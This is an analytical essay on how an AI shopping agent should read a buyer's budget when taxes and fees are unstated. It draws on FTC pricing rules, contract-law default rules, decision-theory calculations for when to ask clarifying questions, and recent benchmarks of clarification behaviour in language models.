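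1. Pricing rules record what reasonable buyers take a price to include.
2. People state spending limits in the same sense.
3. An agent should read a silent instruction as its author most probably meant it.

If all three are true, the legal total is the right default interpretation of a budget. The argument is much stronger for booking fees and resort fees than for tax.

### Do the rules record what buyers expect?

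The FTC judges a price display from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. When some commenters asked it to add the words "reasonable consumer" to part of its fees rule, it replied that the standard was already implicit in the text. A definition of price built on that standard should be some evidence of how buyers understand prices.

The law on deception supports the same conclusion. A hotel that hides a $50 resort fee misleads guests only if they assumed the first price they saw was complete. So when a regulator finds that leaving out a mandatory fee is deceptive, it is also finding that buyers assume the advertised price includes such fees.

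That reasoning doesn't extend to the charges sellers are allowed to leave out. US hotels can omit tax largely because state tax laws differ, and sellers can omit shipping because they may not know the cost in time to include it. Few guests know whether their state taxes the hotel or the guest, so that distinction can hardly affect what they mean by a $400 budget.

There is some evidence that Americans expect tax on top of a price. Slaughter (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* that advertised prices were once what a consumer could expect to pay "(plus tax)". Industry groups told the FTC that consumers understand and have come to expect the taxes that businesses pass on, but those groups wanted to keep taxes out of their advertised prices. At least one member of the public asked to see the full price, with fees and taxes, before choosing. None of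 this is survey evidence, and a person who expects tax on the bill can still want the total to fit within her budget.

The rule's coverage is an even poorer guide to what buyers expect. About 4,650 restaurant owners and 3,781 members of the rental housing industry sent mass mailings opposing the FTC's original proposal, which covered the whole economy. The FTC later narrowed the rule to tickets and lodging. The agency described this as a matter of discretion, saying it would start with the industries where it had first studied drip pricing. It passed the narrower rule 4 to 1, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging*.

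The commissioners who voted for it explained the change differently. Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, called the result bipartisan. Slaughter called it a compromise that won a Republican colleague's support, and thought neither the statute nor the evidence required the compromise. Holyoak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, would have voted against a rule for the whole economy. She believed that such a rule required Congress to act and that the agency hadn't shown that hidden fees were prevalent in other industries.

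None of these reasons concerns how people understand a price. Slaughter quotes an online contact lens shop that adopted a processing fee because its competitors had one, and notes that the fee sometimes doubles the cost. Suppose a buyer asks for lenses "under $50" and the shop lists them at $30 plus a $30 fee. The federal rule doesn't cover lenses, but it would be strange for an agent to count a hotel's resort fee and ignore this one.

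A defender of the legal default can reply that narrowing the rule changed where it applies but not how it defines a total price, so an agent could still use that definition for lenses and rental cars. This is a good reply for mandatory fees. Holyoak disputed how common hidden fees were in other industries, but she still wanted the FTC to pursue businesses that harmed consumers with them.

Changes in the law are a bigger problem. If a traveler asked for a room "under $400" the day before the federal rule took effect and again the day after, they presumably meant the same thing both times.

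Over time, though, a pricing rule can create an expectation that shoppers didn't already have. British shoppers see VAT included in almost every price, so they probably expect it to be, whatever Parliament's reasons for the rule were. American law hasn't created a similar expectation about tax, because it lets one hotel include tax in its price and another leave it out.

### Do people set limits in the same sense?

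The FTC often connects prices with budgets. In explaining its rule, it writes that most consumers rely on price to answer questions such as "Can I afford these concert tickets?" Its business guidance, *Getting to the bottom line*, warns that people don't want to waste time on tickets and rooms that turn out to exceed their budget. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when it adopted the rule, objected to fees that people "haven't budgeted for and can't avoid", as quoted in Fortune's *The only FTC commissioner who didn't vote to crack down* (2024).

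In these statements, officials explain why the rule matters but cite no research on how people set budgets. Their reasoning would also justify including taxes, which the rule doesn't require. A hotel guest can't avoid the $54.60 in tax any more than the $50 resort fee. If a total price is meant to help people see whether they can afford the room, it should include both.

People also base their limits on different things, as the two shoppers in the sales tax example did. Suppose three travelers each set a limit of $400. The first based hers on hotel listings, the second has $400 left in her account, and the third works for a company that caps the room rate at $400 and reimburses taxes and resort fees separately. The $444.60 stay suits the first if the listings showed it at $390, and it suits the third, but the second can't pay for it.

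In a comment to the FTC that Slaughter quotes, a mother in Kentucky described how her daughter, a low-wage worker, rented an apartment she believed she could afford, based on the rent and expected utility bills. The mother wrote that the fees came to nearly 20 percent of the rent. The daughter's budget was limited by her income, so an agent could not have worked out that limit from any definition of advertised rent.

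The legal default requires only that most buyers think alike, and the gap between the travelers depends on the country. In Britain, a traveler who bases a limit on listings has seen prices with VAT, and one who bases it on a bank balance will have to pay VAT, so both would compare the equivalent of $444.60 with their limit. They could still differ over a refundable deposit. In the United States, the first would probably compare $390 and the second $444.60. The assumption that most buyers think alike is therefore more plausible in countries where the law includes tax in the price. In those countries, the legal total is also usually close to the final price.

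The supermarket experiment doesn't settle the American case, because shoppers who overlook tax when choosing a deodorant might have either kind of limit.

### Is the likeliest reading the best default?

Suppose a survey found that 70 percent of Americans who write "under $400" for a hotel mean the price before tax. An agent that always followed the most likely reading would book the stay that totals $444.60 with tax. Whether it should depends on how bad it is to overspend when the user meant the total, compared with skipping a suitable hotel when the user meant the price before tax.

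Let *p* be the chance that the limit excludes tax, *O* the harm from overspending if the limit includes tax, and *M* the harm from missing the room if it excludes tax. Booking is better when (1 − *p*) × *O* is less than *p* × *M*.

Suppose overspending would be as bad for the buyer as losing $45, and missing this hotel would be as bad as losing $10 because the next-best one is only slightly worse. Booking has an expected loss of 0.3 × $45, or $13.50, and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.7 × $10, or $7. The agent should reject the room even though the buyer probably would have accepted it. With these losses, it should book only if the chance that the limit leaves out tax is above about 82 percent.

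The answer changes if this is the last room near a family wedding and missing it would be as bad as losing $100. The expected loss from rejecting it rises to $70, so the agent should book it. The figures are invented, but they show why a survey of what people mean by a budget wouldn't be enough to choose a default.

Misreading the buyer's limit in either direction can produce a similar error in dollars. An agent that wrongly applies the limit before tax can overspend by up to $56 on this kind of stay. One that wrongly includes tax restricts her to rooms and fees of up to $350.88, which is $49.12 less than she was willing to spend on them. The bigger difference is that she can raise her limit after an unsuccessful search, but she may have no remedy after a nonrefundable booking.

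Buyers are also more likely to notice an overspend, which appears on their card statement, than a good hotel that the agent filtered out, which they may never see. They won't complain about a hotel they don't know they missed, so a provider that tuned its agent by counting complaints would make it too strict, unless commission gave the provider a reason to make it more lenient.

Someone who favors the likeliest reading could answer that a wrong guess matters mainly when the agent pays on its own. When the agent is only drawing up a shortlist, it can include the room and state the final price, and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the buyer's time. That seems right, and it suggests that an agent might reasonably use different defaults for the same user when searching and when paying.

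### How contract law fills silences

Contracts leave things out too, and courts need default rules to fill the gaps. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) distinguishes two kinds of default rule. A majoritarian default gives people the term most of them would have chosen, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. A penalty default gives at least one side a term it doesn't want, so that it has a reason to say what it wants instead.

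Under American sales law, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract for goods leaves it out, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. This amounts to a default quantity of zero, which hardly anyone signing a contract would want. Ayres and Gertner explain that the law pushes the parties to state a quantity because they can do so more easily than a court can work one out later.

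They give a similar account of *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, so the mill stood idle longer. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under that rule, a customer who would lose an unusual amount from a delay has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

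A majoritarian default would read a budget the way most buyers mean it, so setting one again requires a survey. A penalty default requires choosing whether to push the buyer or the provider to disclose information, because each has some that the other lacks. The buyer knows how she arrived at $400, while the provider's agent has the room's price, $390 before tax and $444.60 after, so only the agent can tell that the ambiguity matters.

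To push the buyer to say what her limit covers, the agent would refuse to spend anything until she does, much like the zero quantity default. This would work on people who know about the default and don't mind the extra typing. Most users probably wouldn't know about it until they had been penalized, which is too late to help with that purchase.

It makes more sense to push the provider to clarify the budget. If the budget has to include every unavoidable charge unless the buyer says otherwise, a provider that would earn more from a looser reading has to get the buyer's agreement first. The strict reading is useful even if most buyers would have preferred the loose one, because it makes the provider, which is better informed, bring up the tax.

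The analogy isn't perfect, because Ayres and Gertner were writing about two parties who bargain with each other and a court that fills the gap long after the deal. An agent usually notices the gap before buying and can ask the user.

### Law as a guide for AI behavior

Using pricing law to interpret a budget would be one application of the idea that law can help AI systems act well when their instructions are incomplete. Researchers have developed this idea in several ways, and only some of them support reading a budget as the total price defined by law.

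Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI to writing a contract, since neither can specify everything in advance. Human contracts still work because norms and law supply the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases. On this view, an agent needs more than the words "under $400" to interpret a budget, but an advertising statute would be only part of what a person uses to interpret it.

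John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) treats law as a large record of how people turn vague aims into usable directions. Nay considers legal standards, such as a fiduciary's duty to act for another person's benefit, as well as precise rules. A court's reasoning about a vague instruction would be more relevant to reading a budget than the FTC's list of excluded charges.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they serve want them to break it. An agent designed this way would not quote a misleading price. But an agent that books a $444.60 room for someone who said "under $400" hasn't broken a pricing rule, so obeying the law doesn't by itself settle how an agent should read the limit.

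*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and sorts it into three approaches. Developers can have AI systems comply with the content of the law, use lawyers' methods of interpretation, or borrow legal structures such as agency. Reading a budget by the legal definition of price mixes the first two, because it uses the content of a rule for sellers to interpret a buyer's budget.

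That mixture conflicts with one of the survey's points in favor of law, that legal rules are specific to roles. A company director and a public official have different duties, and legal reasoning starts by finding the rules for the role in question. A shopping agent's role is more like that of an assistant running an errand than that of a hotel placing an advertisement. Agency law covers the assistant, and Kolt and colleagues note that it sometimes obliges an agent to ask for clarification.

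The survey also leaves open which method of interpretation an AI system should use. A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, would ask what "under $400" normally means in a request for a hotel. A purposivist would ask what the limit was for. If it was meant to keep the buyer from running out of money, tax counts. A pricing statute could give the textualist a little evidence of usage but would hardly help the purposivist.

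Kolt and colleagues give a reason to prefer law over a company's own choice. Legislatures and agencies make rules in public, while companies write most of the policies that now govern AI systems, with little outside input. The FTC took public comments on its rule, whereas a provider could choose a convenient reading of budgets without telling anyone. But the public debate was about what sellers should disclose, so it gives the FTC's definition no particular authority over what a buyer meant.

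Desai and Riedl are more cautious about moving legal rules into software. They use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. They find that computer science has mostly overlooked the duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest. Their argument would rule out choosing a reading of a budget because it pays the provider more, but it wouldn't by itself settle which reading to use when two pay the same.

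Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* (2026), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that consumer law is outdated because it focuses on policing businesses directly. Established companies have used legal and technical barriers to shut out tools that worked for consumers, including a bargain-hunting shopping assistant. Another example is Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block harassers in bulk until Twitter ended its free access. The article cites newer laws that require dominant businesses to share data with outside digital helpers. Such a law could help the hotel guest more than a definition of "total price", because it could let her agent see the $444.60 before choosing a room.

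### Four defaults for one hotel stay

A developer who has to pick a default could consider at least four, and they treat the same two nights differently.

| Default | Amount compared with $400 | Does the stay fit? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline price | Usually $390 in the US | Usually | How the hotel displays its price |
| Local legal total | $390 in the US, $444.60 under a UK-style rule | Yes in the US, no in the UK | Which law the agent applies |
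| Final price | $444.60 | No | The bill |
| The user's past habits | $390 or $444.60 | Varies | What earlier purchases reveal |

The headline price is the easiest to find, and it suits a buyer who based her budget on similar listings. But it lets the seller decide whether an offer fits the budget. A hotel that unlawfully hid its resort fee would show $340 and look even cheaper, while one that chose to include tax would show $444.60 and lose the booking. There seems to be little reason for a developer to want this default for an agent that can pay.

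An agent that reads the budget as a limit on the local legal total will count the hidden resort fee. But if one hotel voluntarily includes tax in its displayed price and another doesn't, the agent could give different answers for two identical bills. To avoid this, it would need to compare the budget with the lowest total the law permits each hotel to display, rather than the total on the page. It would have to know the tax to work that out for the first hotel, so it could easily use the final price instead.

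Using the final price gives the same result however the hotel displays its charges and whichever country's rules apply. It protects the traveler with $400 in her account, except against deposits, and can be explained to a user in one sentence. But an American who budgets before tax will miss rooms she would have liked, and many sites don't provide the final price until late in the booking.

Of the four, only past habits can show how two buyers differ. If a user has corrected the agent twice for leaving out tax, the agent would be foolish to apply a national average to her third request. Corrections are much better evidence than purchases, though, because fees revealed late in checkout can distort what people buy. An agent that learned from such purchases could mistake the effect of a hidden fee for a standing preference.

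Habits from one setting may also mislead an agent in another. A consultant whose employer caps the room rate on work trips may appear to budget before tax. If her agent applied that pattern to a family holiday, it could spend $56 more than she had set aside. New users have no habits to go by, so a developer who chooses this default still needs another one for them.

### The law as a floor

An agent could treat the legal definition of price as a minimum, rather than adopting it fully or ignoring it. The agent would count a minimum set of charges based on the law unless the user says otherwise. That set would always include mandatory charges. The agent would still count tax toward the user's limit even where the law lets sellers leave it out of an advertisement.

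Kolt and colleagues similarly describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches can build on. They are writing about the conduct of AI systems in general, so applying the phrase to budgets extends their argument.

The position rests on the difference between what the rules require and what they allow. Regulators require sellers to include a resort fee because leaving it out misleads people, which is evidence of what buyers assume. They allow sellers to leave out tax and shipping for reasons that concern sellers and state law, not buyers' assumptions. The wording fits this reading, since the FTC stresses that businesses may exclude government charges but don't have to. A hotel that advertises $444.60 with tax included isn't misstating its price, as it would be if prices excluded tax by definition.

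Using the legal definition of price as a minimum also saves developers some work, because regulators have already decided many awkward cases, such as whether a compulsory breakfast voucher is part of the price of a room.

On the hotel stay, the floor gives $444.60, the same as the final price, because the guest has to pay the tax. The law adds little for an ordinary bill like this, with no deposit or optional extras. It is good evidence that the resort fee counts, but the case for also counting the tax rests on the consequences of mistakes and the value of making the provider speak up. That case would be just as strong if the FTC had never written a rule.

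The word "always" is also a problem. Some legal floors, such as a minimum wage, bind people even if they agree to something else, but a floor for budgets has to be a strong default that users can override. The traveler whose employer caps only the room rate, for example, must be able to say "under $400 before taxes and fees" and have the agent follow it.

American buyers could also turn out to mean their budgets before tax. If 90 percent of them did, the agent would do better to book the room, given the earlier costs of $45 and $10. Good evidence of that kind should override the presumption that a budget includes tax. Until someone collects it, counting tax seems the safer choice for an American agent that pays without approval. The presumption that a budget includes mandatory fees should be harder to override, because the regulators' findings on deception already support it.

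### Purchases across borders

To use the local legal total, an agent also has to know which location's law applies, and a purchase can involve several locations. Kolt and colleagues list places whose law an AI system could follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user or anyone affected by its actions is based. They suggest that a system could identify the right jurisdiction from location data, information about the user or the terms of a contract, but leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies.

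Those options are sensible for an agent that has to obey the law, but most of them make little sense for interpreting a budget. What a buyer means by "under $400" doesn't change when the provider moves its servers from Oregon to Ireland, or because its terms of service choose California law. It depends on how the buyer is used to seeing prices, and location data is a poor guide to that. A German tourist in Chicago, for example, probably still thinks of prices as including tax.

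Applying the buyer's home law looks like a better choice, though it can produce odd results. Suppose a Chicagoan asks for two nights in London for under $400, and the hotel shows the equivalent of $444.60, including $54.60 in VAT. An agent following the American convention would subtract the VAT, get $390 and report that the room was within her budget, but she would find no price below $444.60 on the hotel's page.

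Following the destination's law works well for that booking but fails for a trip in the opposite direction. A Londoner who asks for two nights in Chicago for under $400 is used to prices that include tax. An agent that followed the American convention would book the $390 room, and she would be surprised by the $444.60 charge with tax.

The law that applies to the seller is sometimes unclear even to lawyers. The FTC counted foreign hotels with websites aimed at Americans when it estimated the cost of its rule, so a London hotel with such a site appears to be covered. The rule lets sellers leave out charges imposed by a "Federal, State, Tribal, or local government" but doesn't mention foreign governments, so it is uncertain whether the hotel could leave VAT out of the price it shows the Chicagoan. An agent that used the legal total would have to resolve that question before it could tell her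 whether the room fits her budget.

If the final price is the default, the agent doesn't need to choose among the three laws, but it has more charges to add up. A camera that costs $380 from an overseas shop might arrive with $60 in import tax and a courier's fee, which the buyer must pay to get the camera. Her card may also charge a foreign currency fee. On a hotel bill of £300, a 3 percent card fee adds £9, which would put the total over a limit of £305. The hotel has no reason to know about that fee, and no pricing rule would require the hotel to show it, so the agent would have to get it from the terms of the buyer's card.

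## When an agent should ask instead of assume

A default interpretation is a guess about what a buyer meant, and an agent can often ask instead. A buyer can answer "Does your $400 include tax and fees?" in a few seconds. But an agent that asks about everything saves its user little work. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026), a position paper on agents that pay for product information, argues that an agent that asked twenty questions before every purchase would be worse than the online shop it replaced.

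### Comparing a question with a guess

The hotel stay from earlier costs $390 before tax and $444.60 after, and the buyer's limit is $400. An agent can read the limit loosely and book the room, or read it strictly and pass the room over. Let *p* be the chance that the user counts all charges, *A* the loss from an unwanted overspend, *B* the loss from passing over an acceptable offer, and *c* the cost of a question. (In the earlier calculation for this hotel, *p* was the chance of the opposite.)

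The average loss is *pA* for the loose reading and (1 − *p*)*B* for the strict one. As before, an agent that can't ask should choose the reading with the smaller average loss. An agent that can ask should do so when that loss is greater than *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *A* is $45 and *B* is $20. The loose reading loses $31.50 on average and the strict one loses $6, so without asking, the agent would skip the room. Asking can save at most that $6, so the agent should ask only if the question costs the user less than that. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, a half-minute question costs 25 cents. The agent should therefore usually ask, unless it would interrupt something important or has already asked several questions.

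The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory that Ronald Howard, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed in the 1960s. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI assistants. The paper's method, REVOIR, simulates the answers a user might give and estimates how much they would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the expected result after asking, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the result of acting immediately. The paper didn't study budgets, so the hotel calculation extends its approach.

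A question can be more valuable when the agent is less unsure, because the two possible mistakes can cause different losses. With losses of $45 and $20, asking saves $10 on average when the two readings are equally likely. It saves $13.85, the most any question about this room can save, when there is a 31 percent chance that the user counts all charges. An agent that asked whenever its uncertainty passed a fixed threshold would ignore the difference between the two losses.

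Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had preferences the assistant didn't know, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would react to the questions.

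#### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the limit has only two readings, that the agent knows the room's full price, and that the room will still be available after the buyer answers. It also assumes that she answers accurately and that the agent follows her answer. If she hasn't thought about tax and replies "I guess so," asking saves less than the formula predicts.

The agent also has to estimate *p*, *A* and *B*, and the result can depend heavily on them. For the last room near the family wedding, with its $100 loss, the expected loss from the strict reading is $30 instead of $6. Asking is then worthwhile at any cost below $30, although the chance that the buyer counts tax hasn't changed.

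An agent can also undervalue a question by considering it on its own. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that an answer may be useful mainly because it makes a later question useful. For example, a buyer who says her limit is before tax may still need to say whether the resort fee counts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has the same weakness because it looks only one step ahead.

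#### When mistakes are easy to undo

An overspend does less harm if the buyer can easily reverse it. If she can cancel the room for free, an unwanted booking might cause her only $2 worth of trouble. The loose reading of her budget then loses her $1.40 on average, while the strict reading still loses her $6. The agent should book the room, tell her the full price and let her object, unless asking her first would cause less than $1.40 worth of trouble.

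In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared users who could correct a wrong answer with users who couldn't. With a small language model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose for all the other methods.

*SpecEval* (2025) quotes a version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, that gave similar advice. It said a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and should usually attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious. It listed a financial transaction as an example of an action that may be hard to reverse.

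### When the answer would change the purchase

Asking a buyer what she meant by her limit matters only when her answer could change which offer the agent chooses. Suppose her limit is $400, and the agent finds the Grand at $444.60 and the Station Hotel at $392, with all charges included in both prices. If the Station Hotel also suits her better, the agent should book it whatever she meant by $400.

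If the Grand suits her better, her answer matters, and *B* is the difference in value between the two hotels. If the Grand is better by only $5, following the strict reading loses her $1.50 on average, which may not justify interrupting her. If no hotel fits the strict reading, *B* could be the value of the whole trip.

The agent therefore usually needs to search before it can tell whether a question is worth asking. Searching first also lets it ask a more specific question, such as "The Grand is $444.60 with tax. Is that within your budget?" The buyer can answer that without working out a general rule for her budgets.

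Asking early can still make sense if the buyer is slow to reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes how agents should share one person's limited attention, using the example of a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. An agent that asks early can keep working while it waits, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A shopping agent could withdraw its question about tax if it found a better hotel that fit the budget whether or not the budget included tax. But the paper found that having more work to do in the meantime can lead agents to ask sooner, which puts more demand on the person's attention.

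### Avoiding questions by bounding the total

An agent can often tell whether an offer fits the budget without knowing its exact final price. To get an upper bound, it adds the most expensive delivery option to the listed price and applies the local tax rate. If the result is within the limit, the offer fits regardless of which charges count toward the budget. If the listed price alone is over the limit, the offer doesn't fit, whichever other charges count.

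Suppose a buyer wants a desk chair for under $400. The shop offers delivery for $5, $12 or $25, and an 8 percent tax applies to both the chair and the delivery.

| Listed price | With $5 delivery and tax | With $25 delivery and tax | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 | $361.80 | $383.40 | Buy it with any delivery option |
| $360 | $394.20 | $415.80 | Buy it with $5 delivery |
| $385 | $421.20 | $442.80 | Ask, or choose another chair |
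| $405 | $442.80 | $464.40 | Reject it |

The agent should ask what the limit covers only for the $385 chair. If the buyer could be in a hurry, it might need to ask about delivery time for the $360 chair, since the $5 delivery may be slow.

An upper bound is reliable only if it includes every charge. A handling fee that first appears at checkout could put the $330 chair over the limit, so the agent should still check the final price before it pays. Applying the standard tax rate to an exempt item is a safer mistake, because the actual total will be lower than the bound.

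The agent can also reject an offer for another reason before working out the price. For the resort whose rate page didn't mention tax, the buyer in the test required free cancellation until the day before arrival. The resort didn't allow that, so de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could reject the stay without calculating the total.

### When the unknown is the seller's total

A buyer can tell an agent what her limit covers, but not how much tax the seller will add. An agent that confuses these two kinds of doubt could ask her a question she can't answer. The shopping prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent score its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. A similar split would let an agent recognize when it understands the budget but doesn't know what the total will be.

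Uncertainty about the full bill seems to be common. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked whether they could work out the all-in total at 330 merchants, and could do so at only 18. The check failed at 178. At 137 of these, the pages didn't mention tax, mentioned it without a rate or left it until checkout. At the other 41, the obstacle was shipping. The remaining 134 merchants neither passed nor failed, for reasons such as a page that the software couldn't read.

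Nearly all of the 330 merchants were retailers selling in the United States and Canada. Of these merchants, 227 came from a catalog of stores on one commerce platform, 90 came from a list of large retailers, and 13 were partners of a company that runs a shopping agent. For each merchant, the software checked one product page, the home page, and any policy pages it could find against a standard order for one item, delivered to a New York ZIP code, with a budget 25 percent above the displayed price. The scoring rules didn't use a language model to read the pages.

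When the researchers repeated checks a day later, only 1.5 percent gave a different result. This shows that the rules were consistent, but not that their results accurately reflected the pages.

To test the rules' accuracy, the researchers had an AI model review 192 of the verdicts on costs, delivery and returns, using saved copies of the pages. The model agreed with 120 of them, or 62 percent. It agreed with 85 percent of the verdicts that passed a merchant and 57 percent of those that failed one. In most of the errors, the rules failed a merchant over a term that its page did state. The true number of merchants with a determinable total may therefore be higher than 18, but the review can't be used to correct that figure because it covered several kinds of terms and didn't sample the verdicts in proportion to the full results. No person has reviewed the disagreements.

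The researchers also scanned the sites from Ontario, and 30 merchants showed prices in Canadian dollars or pounds, so some results may be for a different market from the one in the order. They work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

#### Using tax rates from elsewhere

The study leaves open whether an agent may use a tax rate that the merchant doesn't publish. The software didn't use one, so a page that had only "plus tax" failed the check even though the law sets the rate. This choice could account for many of the 137 tax failures. Sales tax in New York City is a little under 9 percent, below the 25 percent margin in the test budget. For a $300 item, the budget would be $375 and the tax about $27, leaving about $48 for shipping. If the shipping charge was known to be lower than that, an agent that could look up the tax rate could confirm that the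 order was within budget.

This is an inference from the study's design, since the researchers didn't run the test that way. Using public tax rates would help most with ordinary goods sent to a known address. Hotel taxes are harder to look up because a city may add a fixed nightly charge to a percentage rate. But an agent that refused to use public tax rates would reject or ask about many offers it could have approved with simple arithmetic.

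An agent can't fill some gaps from public information. In the researchers' smaller study of four merchants, one hotel's site showed a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the requested dates. The agent would have to open the booking page or contact the hotel. If it couldn't do either, it could ask the buyer, "I can't confirm the fee. Would you pay up to $450?" The agent still wouldn't know the price, but her answer could set a new limit that covers the worst case.

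### How language models use questions

Researchers have tested when language models ask questions, though mostly on tasks other than shopping. They found that models often fail to ask when they need to, and that many of the models' questions are unhelpful.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes or obscures information that an agent needs for software and database tasks. Models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask a person for help. The models could have asked, so they seem to have struggled to recognize what was missing.

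More reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. In the experiment with ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning settings. They suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the question. A shopping agent could similarly compare hotels more carefully while using the wrong budget.

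Simply telling an agent to ask may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training can help, as the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6 percent of underspecified instructions. Across a mix of complete and incomplete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95 percent of the time.

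#### Asking about the wrong thing

When agents ask questions, they often don't ask about the information that is missing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave nine models 74 web tasks such as booking travel and ordering food. A language model playing one of 44 invented people rewrote each task in that person's words, sometimes leaving out requirements, and answered the agent's questions. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the task's requirements.

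The researchers then required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, its average completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking may have done harm when the original instruction was complete. On tasks that involved an action, such as booking a stay, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated users replied with requirements that weren't in the instruction.

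Some of this damage may come from the simulation. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the test website had data only for 2024. A real buyer would know which year she was traveling, but she could still invent a preference when asked about something she hadn't considered. An agent should therefore avoid asking what "$400 all in" covers.

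A good answer helps only if the agent applies it correctly. Li, Cao and colleagues looked at the runs in which a rewritten request scored lower than the original. In about 60 percent of them, the main cause was that the agent acted on a requirement the user had mentioned but got it wrong. An agent that learns at the start of a search that the budget includes tax has to apply that at checkout, perhaps dozens of steps later.

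#### How many questions are enough

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited the number of questions that eight models could ask on 382 customer service and shopping tasks. With one to three questions, the models kept 86 to 94 percent of the score they earned with unlimited questions. But they earned much of that score without asking any questions, so these percentages understate the effect of the limits. With one question, the models kept only 49 percent of the improvement that came from asking, and with three they kept 80 percent.

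The shopping tasks come closest to the budget problem. A simulated shopper began with a short request such as "Find me milks & creams" and revealed package sizes, dietary needs and price limits only when asked. Shoppers held back about seven requirements on average, and models allowed unlimited questions still learned only 31 percent of them. The tasks tested whether an agent would ask for a price limit, but not whether it would ask what the limit covered.

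The agent should therefore weigh a question about tax against questions about size, material and delivery date. If it may ask only two questions, it should choose the ones that would prevent the largest losses. In the hotel example, knowing whether the buyer needs one bed or two could easily be worth more than the $6.

Models also differ in how much they gain from each question. On telecom support tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and improved its score by 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and improved by 31.9. *LHAW* (2026) found a similar difference among older models. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the most overall, but on two of the three sets of tasks it gained the least per question.

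### Repeated questions and remembered answers

An agent that asks the same buyer about tax every week wastes her time. In the study by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, a second step used a memory of the user's earlier replies to review each question before the agent sent it. This step could approve the question, improve it, or block it if the answer was already known or available through the agent's tools. With the same limit on questions, it reduced the researchers' measure of user effort by about 13 percent, with little loss in task score.

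The agent needed the memory to review its questions well. Without it, the agent dropped useful and useless questions alike, and scored slightly lower than an agent that skipped the review but required the same amount of effort from the user.

In the shopping tasks, the review also sometimes mistakenly treated options listed on product pages as the shopper's choices, so it blocked necessary questions. A shopping agent could similarly see "$390 plus tax" on a hotel's page and record that the buyer's budget excludes tax. To avoid this, it should store the buyer's own words separately from what it finds on websites.

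The shopping agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) first searches its memory for relevant preferences, then asks if it finds none, and buys nothing if no option matches them all. For a budget, the agent would look for a statement such as "my hotel limits include tax" before asking about the limit.

An answer the agent can reuse is worth more than one that settles a single purchase. If the buyer will face ten similar choices over the next year and a question would save her $6 each time, asking once could save her up to $60. The question would then be worth asking even if it cost her $8, which is more than it would save on one hotel room. To get a reusable answer, the agent should ask what her limits usually include instead of asking only about the Grand.

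A buyer may change her mind after answering, though. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which simulated users can change what they want without saying so, sometimes because a question made them reconsider. A buyer who said last year that tax didn't count toward her budget might have less money now. An agent can allow for this by mentioning the remembered answer when it presents an offer, for example "$390 before tax, as you usually budget, and $444.60 in total." She can then correct it without answering another question.

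### Confirmation before payment

A user can catch a misread budget on a confirmation screen even if the agent never asked about it. The review page in Google's agentic checkout shows the item's original price, its reduced price and the user's target price, so the user can see whether the item reached the target. To check a limit on the final price, the user would need to see the total with shipping and tax next to the limit.

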